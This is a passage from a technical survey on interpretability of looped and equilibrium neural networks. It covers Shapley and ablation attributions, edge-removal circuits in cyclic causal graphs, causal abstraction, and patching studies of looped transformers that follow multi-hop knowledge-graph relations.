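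The effects overlap because ablating either unit also reduces the other's activation. The same happens in a feedforward network if one ablated unit feeds another. A researcher can avoid this kind of overlap there by comparing units within the same layer, which don't affect each other, but this isn't possible for the two units in the loop.

Shapley values remove the double counting by averaging each unit's effect over the two orders of removal. Removing unit 1 first lowers y by 9, and removing unit 2 then changes nothing. Removing unit 2 first lowers y by 6, and removing unit 1 then lowers it by another 3. The averages are 6 for unit 1 and 3 for unit 2.

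| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value × direct effect on y | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Ablation | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Value × shift effect | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Shapley values of the ablations | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| External input × shift effect | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Three of these methods are complete, but they measure different things. The direct method shows which units pass the output to the readout. The last one shows where the external input enters the network, so unit 2 gets no attribution because x2 is zero. Shapley values measure how much the output falls, on average, as units are removed in random order.

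Lundstrom and colleagues discuss conductance as an extension of integrated gradients to internal units. It accumulates the gradient that passes through a unit along the path from the baseline. In an equilibrium network, the result depends on which gradient the software returns. The direct effects give 5 and 4, while the adjoint gives 15 and 10.

Computing exact Shapley values requires a separate equilibrium for every set of clamped units, or 1,048,576 equilibria for 20 units. Sampling random orders takes less computation, but each order over 1,000 units still requires about 1,000 solves. Every clamped network must also have a single equilibrium, which is guaranteed only if the SCM is simple.

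The result also depends on how a unit's absence is defined. Merrill and colleagues criticize Shapley values in general on this point, since a model's equations do not specify its output when an input is missing. Researchers often represent an absent unit by its average value instead of zero. Suppose both units average 4 over some dataset. Clamping both at 4 lowers y from 9 to 8, so their Shapley values must sum to 1. Clamping unit 1 alone lowers y by 1.8, and clamping unit 2 alone changes nothing because it is already at 4. The Shapley values are therefore 1.4 for unit 1 and −0.4 for unit 2. Unit 2 receives negative credit, even though clamping it alone does not change its value, because the clamp stops it from responding to unit 1.

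### Dividing the output among repetitions

The unrolled graph offers a way to avoid overlap, because copies of the units at the same repetition do not affect each other. The network is at rest, so every recent copy of unit 1 holds 5 and every recent copy of unit 2 holds 4. Multiplying each copy's value by its effect on y gives a complete division if the input added after that repetition also receives a share:

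| Copies used | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Input added afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last repetition | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| One earlier | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Two earlier | 2 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Three earlier | 1.6 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 9 |
| Many earlier | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The units account for the whole output at the last repetition and almost none of it many repetitions earlier, even though their values are the same at both. Any figure for the state's contribution therefore has to be given for a specific repetition. Adding a unit's shares over all repetitions gives 15 for unit 1 and 10 for unit 2, which is the same double counting that comes from multiplying values by shift effects.

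Comparing inputs is also difficult. Salvatori and Forasassi note that the number of repetitions needed to reach the fixed point varies with the input, so the output may be divided among more copies for one image than for another. The division does not apply to the states that Broyden's method or Anderson acceleration produces, because they are not successive layer outputs. Division by repetition is most useful for looped models that always run the same small number of passes.

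### Units that never reach the output directly

*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten and colleagues, 2026) uses an equilibrium Jacobian to study a trained network that removes noise from images. The network is a simple counterpart of the diffusion models that generate pictures. Each unit has an image feature, such as a short edge at a particular position and angle. The units excite and inhibit one another until their activities settle, and the restored image is the sum of their features, each weighted by its unit's activity.

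Implicit differentiation then gives the Jacobian, which contains the effect of each noisy pixel on each restored one. Its main patterns followed contours in the image, including contours with gaps. The units involved lay along those contours and had matching orientations. Yun and colleagues identified these units approximately, by projecting the pixel patterns onto the units' features, which avoids computing the full Jacobian between units.

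Yun and colleagues' formula for the Jacobian is correct, but the series they print to explain it does not match it. For one active unit with recurrent weight w and step size η, the formula gives a response of 1/w, while the series gives 1/(1 − ηw). The paper's pictures of activity spreading from unit to unit use the powers of the weight matrix from this series. The pictures show which units are connected, but their stages do not add up to the actual response. Yun and colleagues trained the network with gradients from only one to three unrolled steps, so the exact formula applies to their analysis but not to the training.

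The ablations show why direct and total effects need to be measured separately. In a version trained on faces, about 30% of the units had almost blank features, and an image built from these units alone showed nothing visible. But when Yun and colleagues replaced the units' activity with averages, image quality fell sharply at high noise levels, and the patterns in the Jacobian no longer coordinated distant parts of the face. The units affected the image only through other units, so multiplying each unit's activity by its direct effect on the image would have given them almost no credit.

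## Circuits in a graph that contains loops

In the image-denoising network that Yun and colleagues studied, the units with nearly blank features mattered only because of their connections to other units. A circuit is the set of edges (arrows in the causal graph) that produce a behaviour, so it includes these connections, which scores for individual units miss. A loop makes this definition ambiguous because one edge in the graph of the equilibrium equations corresponds to many edges in the unrolled graph.

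An equilibrium circuit is a set of edges in the equilibrium equations, so removing an edge removes it from every repetition. An unrolled circuit is a set of edges in the unrolled graph, where the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 is a separate edge at each repetition. An unrolled circuit can therefore include that connection at the fifth repetition but not at the sixth. Neither term is established, but each applies the ordinary definition of a circuit to one of the two causal graphs.

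### Removing an edge and solving again

To test an edge of an equilibrium circuit, a researcher deletes its term from the receiving unit's equation, solves for the new equilibrium and compares the outputs. The sending unit keeps its own equation and its other connections. In the two-unit network with x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, this gives:

| Edge removed | z1 | z2 | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
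| z1 → z2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| z2 → z1 | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Without the feedback edge, z2 → z1, unit 1 receives only x1 and settles at 3. Unit 2 still responds to unit 1 and contributes 2.4 to the output. Clamping unit 2 to zero would remove both the feedback and this contribution.

The network that remains after this cut is an ordinary feedforward circuit with y = 1.8 x1, whereas the full network has y = 3 x1. Its output is 40% too small for every value of x1, but it correlates perfectly with the full network's output. A researcher who scored the circuit by correlation could therefore conclude that the loop has no effect.

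Deleting a term sets the signal along that edge to zero, which may be far from anything the receiving unit normally gets. The edge can instead carry a value from another run. For example, when x1 = 6, unit 2 settles at 8. If the feedback edge carries that 8 while x1 is still 3, the network settles at (7, 5.6) and y = 12.6.

The altered equations need the same checks for a reachable equilibrium as they do after a clamp, and edge removal is riskier in one respect. A contraction (in ordinary distance) remains a contraction when a researcher clamps a unit, but it may not survive the loss of a single edge. Take this network:

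z1 = 0.65 z1 + 0.65 z2 + x
z2 = 0.65 z1 − 0.65 z2

Each repetition brings any two states at least 8% closer together. Without unit 2's self-inhibition, disturbances eventually grow by about 5% per repetition, and the network no longer settles.

For an unrolled circuit, the researcher removes the edge at one repetition and leaves its other copies in place. If the two-unit network has already settled, removing the feedback edge has these effects:

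| Repetition without the feedback edge | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 7 | 2 |
| One earlier | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Two earlier | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Three earlier | 8.36 | 0.64 |
| All | 5.4 | 3.6 |

A search that kept only copies with an effect of at least 0.5 would keep the last four. With all earlier copies removed, those four still give y = 8.42, so the circuit looks nearly complete. The edge does the same thing at every repetition, but the circuit makes the feedback seem to happen late in the computation because the effects of early removals have faded.

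### Effects that share an edge

Raising x1 by 1 raises y by 3. If a researcher removes z1 → z2, the effect falls to 1, so 2 of the 3 depend on that edge. Removing the feedback edge instead leaves an effect of 1.8, so 1.2 depend on the feedback. Another 1 reaches the output directly from unit 1 without using either edge. These amounts add up to 4.2, because some walks use both edges:

| Walk from x1 to y | Weight | Uses z1 → z2 | Uses z2 → z1 |
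|---|---|---|---|
| z1, y | 1 | No | No |
| z1, z2, y | 0.8 | Once | No |
| z1, z2, z1, y | 0.4 | Once | Once |
| z1, z2, z1, z2, y | 0.32 | Twice | Once |
| All longer walks | 0.48 | At least twice | At least twice |

Every walk that uses the feedback edge has already used z1 → z2, so the 2 includes the 1.2. Edges in series also share paths in a feedforward network, but a path there uses each edge at most once, while a walk around a loop can use the same edge more than once.

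A common shortcut estimates the drop in output from removing an edge, without solving again, by multiplying the edge's weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. For the feedback edge, this gives 0.5 × 12 = 6, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 3.6. The estimate is too high because the derivative counts a walk once for each time it uses the edge. Removing each copy of the edge separately in the unrolled graph and adding up the drops gives the same figure of 6. For z1 → z2, the estimate is 10, which is more than the whole output.

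Edges into the readout avoid the problem, because every walk to y crosses exactly one of them. The edge from unit 1 carries 1.67 of the effect of 3, and the edge from unit 2 carries the other 1.33. These shares account for the whole effect, but they don't show how the signal moved between the units beforehand.

A path-specific effect is the part of an effect that travels along chosen paths. In a loop, the equilibrium equations can separate walks that use an edge from walks that avoid it, but not walks that use it once from walks that use it twice. The walks that use the feedback edge exactly once contribute 0.72 (0.4 + 0.32). Isolating that amount requires separate copies of the units for successive trips around the loop, which means unrolling at least part of it.

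### Drawing a box around the loop

Another approach is to treat the loop as a single component. Two units belong to the same component if each influences the other, directly or through other units. The components cannot form a loop, because units on such a loop would all influence one another and so belong to the same component. In the example, units 1 and 2 form one component. If a third unit took input from unit 2 but influenced neither unit, it would be its own component, and a researcher could solve for the first two units together and then for the third.

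Looped language models can be usefully divided by token, because later tokens do not influence earlier ones and so no strongly connected component can span two tokens. The graph of components runs from left to right through the text. Within a token, most units read from and write to the same state vector, so they probably form one large component that contains most of the token's computation.

Under the marginalisation theorem of Bongers and colleagues, a box can replace a group of units if the model is uniquely solvable with respect to that group. The researcher solves for the units in the group and substitutes the solution into the remaining equations. The smaller model gives the same results for the remaining units, whether or not any of them are clamped, and the same counterfactuals.

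To hide unit 2 in the example, substitute its equation, z2 = x2 + 0.8 z1, into the other two:

z1 = x1 + 0.5 x2 + 0.4 z1
y = 1.8 z1 + x2

With x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, the smaller model gives z1 = 5 and y = 9, as before. Clamping z1 at 10 gives y = 18, which also matches the full network. The coefficient 0.4 now represents the whole loop through unit 2. Setting it to zero cuts the feedback edge and gives y = 5.4. Cutting z1 → z2 would also require changing the 1.8 to 1, and someone who had only the smaller model would not know that both coefficients depend on that edge.

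Bongers and colleagues treat the first equation as equivalent to z1 = (x1 + 0.5 x2) / 0.6, because both determine the same z1. The two forms agree under a clamp, but a shift that adds 5 to the right-hand side raises z1 to 13.33 in the first form and to 10 in the second. A researcher who plans to use shifts should therefore keep the first form.

Some groups cannot be hidden, such as unit 1 in the network with perfect adaptation, although unit 2 can be. As shown earlier, clamping unit 2 can leave that network without an equilibrium, but a model whose only unit is clamped always has a solution, so no model of unit 2 alone can match the full network. Bongers and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a group cannot be hidden if its equations lack a solution for some outside values.

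In linear models, marginalisation leaves an arrow between two remaining units only if a path connects them directly or through hidden units, although paths that cancel may leave no arrow. In other models, marginalisation can produce an arrow where there was no path. In the earlier example, clamping x1 changes x4 without any chain of arrows between them. Hiding the two variables between them leaves x4 = x1, so there is now an arrow from x1 to x4.

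### What a circuit computes

Researchers usually want to claim that a circuit carries out some simpler algorithm, such as adding two numbers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when such a claim is correct. They treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. One map, τ, translates network states into algorithm states, and another, ω, translates interventions. The algorithm describes the network exactly if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

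τ(solutions of the network under i) = solutions of the algorithm under ω(i)

The definition allows loops, so the network and the algorithm may each have several solutions or none. If an edited network has no equilibrium, the edited algorithm must have no solution. If the edited network has three equilibria, each must correspond to a solution of the edited algorithm, and the algorithm must have no other solutions.

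The tanh unit z = tanh(2z + x) can satisfy this condition. The unit counts as "on" when z is at least 0 and "off" otherwise. The proposed algorithm is a switch that turns on when x exceeds 0.533, turns off when x falls below −0.533, and otherwise keeps its setting. At x = 0.5, the unit's equilibria are −0.802, −0.585 and 0.986, which translate to off, off and on. The switch's equation also allows both off and on at that input, so the two sets of settings match.

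Even with this match, the unit can behave differently from the switch, because the condition compares equilibria and does not specify which one a given run will reach. For example, the earlier patch from −0.802 to −0.5 leaves the unit "off" by this definition, so the switch should stay off, but the unit ends up on.

Geiger and colleagues also show how an unrolled model can become an equilibrium model. Their example is bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. They first hide the individual comparisons. Next, they merge each list position's values across all the passes into one variable that holds its history. These histories constrain one another, so the graph now has loops. Finally, they keep only the value at which each history settles.

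This construction loses information that would matter in a carry loop like Ouro. For example, any sorted list is a fixed point of bubble sort. If someone replaces one entry after the third pass, the final list contains the replacement, because later passes read only the current list. The final model has no variable for an entry after the third pass, so it cannot describe that intervention.

Researchers test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions, also called activation patching, by counting how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after corresponding patches. Geiger and colleagues define these interventions for acyclic models, where a unit has exactly one value for each source input. In a DEQ with several equilibria, the value to copy could depend on where the solver started. Applied work can avoid this issue. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions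 of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025), for example, restricts its method to acyclic models and tests it on an ordinary transformer.

### Circuits that advance with each pass

The most detailed circuits so far come from small looped transformers that solve problems in steps. Liang and colleagues trained two such models on made-up knowledge graphs. Each prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model must follow the relations one by one and name the final entity. Each training problem had at most 11 of these steps, called hops, and the models got feedback only on the final answer.

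One model, MR-Loop, re-reads its input on every pass, and the number of passes grows with the length of the input. It always stores the current entity at the equals sign, where it later gives its answer. On each pass, the equals sign attends to the next relation, and the model applies that relation to the stored entity. When Liang and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the equals sign after each pass, they found the correct intermediate entity every time, even on 14-hop problems.

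They tested this description by swapping states between problems. If the equals sign holds the entity and the other positions determine the relation, then copying the equals sign's state from one problem (the donor) into another (the recipient) should make the model apply the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity. It did in every case at hop 5 and in 95.2% of cases at hop 14.

They also replaced a relation's state with the same relation's state from a different pass, without changing the prompt. On inputs longer than those in training, restoring the previous relation's earlier state made the model apply that relation again in 54 of 59 cases. Giving the next relation its state from a later pass made the model skip it in 54 of 58. A relation's state therefore encodes both its identity and whether the model has used it yet.

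Liang and colleagues computed this marker as the average difference between a relation's state on the pass that uses it and its state two passes later. At hop 14, replacing a relation's state with its used-up state reduced accuracy to 9.4%. Adding the marker restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as in the unedited model, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. They had measured the marker only on relations 5 to 11, so the model appears to reuse one mechanism beyond the lengths it saw in training.

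The other model, DR-Loop, reads its input only once. It stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it, and each pass extends these entities one or two positions further along the prompt. Swapping the state at position 5 changed the next entity as predicted in 90.6% of 64 problems, and the final answer nine hops later in 73.4%.

DR-Loop's states also become less useful as they age. An old copy of the second entity was still readable in 96.9% of cases. But when Liang and colleagues moved it to the frontier, the model gave the correct next entity an average score of 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a new copy. Adding a direction that separates new states from old ones raised the score to 0.698.

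These circuits do not repeat perfectly. MR-Loop's marker weakened from about 28 units at relation 15 to 9 at relation 23, and the model failed on long problems. The two models differ in several ways besides their passes, so comparing them does not show why each learned its method. On other tasks, where several intermediate states lead to the same answer, the models could answer correctly without a clear trace of every step.

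### Following facts stored in the weights

In those experiments, the prompt gave the relations, but the model had to apply them using its own knowledge of the graph. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, 2026) examined the same kind of computation in a larger model, whose four-layer block always ran six times during training. They gave the model ten-hop problems and trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate entities from its state.

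At the start of each pass, they found the last hop at which the classifiers could confidently identify every entity up to that point. They replaced the entity at that hop with one from another problem with the same remaining relations, changing only the 199 of 768 directions that the classifiers used to tell entities apart. The table shows how often the model's answer after all six passes was the one implied by the new entity.

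| Patch at the start of pass | Furthest hop read | Entity directions | Whole state | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

Patching at pass 1 succeeded 98.6% of the time, but a random patch also succeeded 51% of the time. The model had not yet computed any intermediate entity at that point, so the patch was closer to changing the prompt than to replacing an intermediate entity.

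A further control supports this interpretation. When the donor problem had reached the same entity through different relations, patching it in preserved the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. The patch therefore seems to transfer the entity with little information about the relations used to reach it. All of these results come from one set of trained weights.

The frontier moves two or three hops per pass, so one pass covers more than one reasoning step. An unrolled circuit for this model has to assign the same four layers different hops on each pass, with early hops on pass 2 and late ones on pass 5. The timing may also depend more on how the model was trained than on what the task requires. In separate experiments on recalling single facts, Massoli and colleagues found that models trained only on their final output retrieved facts gradually, while models trained to answer after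 every pass had nearly all the information available after the first pass.

### When nothing is left at rest

MR-Loop's mechanism depends on differences between passes. At a fixed point, a relation has the same state on every pass, so it cannot be unused on one pass and used up on the next. If MR-Loop reached a fixed point after answering, the equals sign would hold only the final entity, not the earlier ones. The equilibrium equations might describe how the answer persists, but they would not contain the steps that produced it, so this circuit exists only in the unrolled graph.

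DR-Loop is a less clear case. Because it leaves every entity at its own position, it could conceivably have an equilibrium in which each entity is the result of applying the next relation to the entity before it. All the steps would then hold at the same time, and an equilibrium circuit could describe them. In the trained model, however, a state stops supporting the next step as it ages, even when its content is intact, which is evidence against this account.

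Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, tested how much of this depends on training. Their looped transformers simulated small machines that change state with each input symbol. The answer for position k first appeared on pass k. In each of ten models, swapping the state at position 8 on pass 8 correctly redirected all 24 later steps in all 237 cases. But models trained only on the final position kept 22.3% of their final answers when they ran for 64 passes instead of 32. These models re-read their input on every pass, so input injection alone does not preserve the answer.

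Zhou and colleagues largely fixed this by training on one randomly chosen position per example. The models then kept 99.8% of their final answers at pass 64, and all 32 positions were correct in 96% of examples. A circuit that advances step by step can therefore leave a lasting record of its steps.

But the state can keep changing after a lasting answer appears. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position on the pass where its answer appeared, accuracy in those same models fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing each position four passes later did no harm, but by then the next few positions had already computed their answers, so the result does not show that they could have worked from a settled state. A maze-solving network behaved similarly. It solved none of 32 mazes when they froze each pixel as soon as its answer appeared, and all 32 when they waited four more passes.

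### Choosing which circuit to look for

An equilibrium circuit suits a network that settles to a fixed point and computes its output from that point. The circuit contains each connection once, so its size does not grow with the number of passes. It is the natural choice for most DEQs, because their solvers do not produce a sequence of successive layer outputs that could be unrolled. Among looped transformers, it best suits those whose attention patterns repeat from pass to pass, as Blayney and colleagues found in models that settle.

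An unrolled circuit suits a model that stops after a set number of passes, especially if the model uses different passes for different steps. It can show on which passes a connection matters, which an equilibrium circuit cannot. Its main weakness is its size. Removing one copy of an edge may also understate the edge's importance, because later passes can rebuild what is missing, as they did after single-loop edits in Ouro.

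A researcher unsure whether to use an equilibrium circuit or an unrolled one can remove an edge on one pass at a time and see how the effect varies. An equilibrium circuit suits the settled two-unit network better, because the effect there depends only on how many passes remain before the output. It is 2 for the last pass, 1.6 for the one before, and so on. In MR-Loop, the connection from a relation to the equals sign should matter mainly on the pass that uses that relation, however many passes follow, and this pattern favours an unrolled circuit.

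The circuit studies by Liang, Massoli, Zhou and their colleagues all concern looped networks that run for a chosen number of passes, not DEQs. It is unclear whether anyone has published a full circuit analysis of a DEQ. The image-denoising study by Yun and colleagues comes close, but they did not remove individual connections and solve for the equilibrium again, so they did not establish which connections the network needs.
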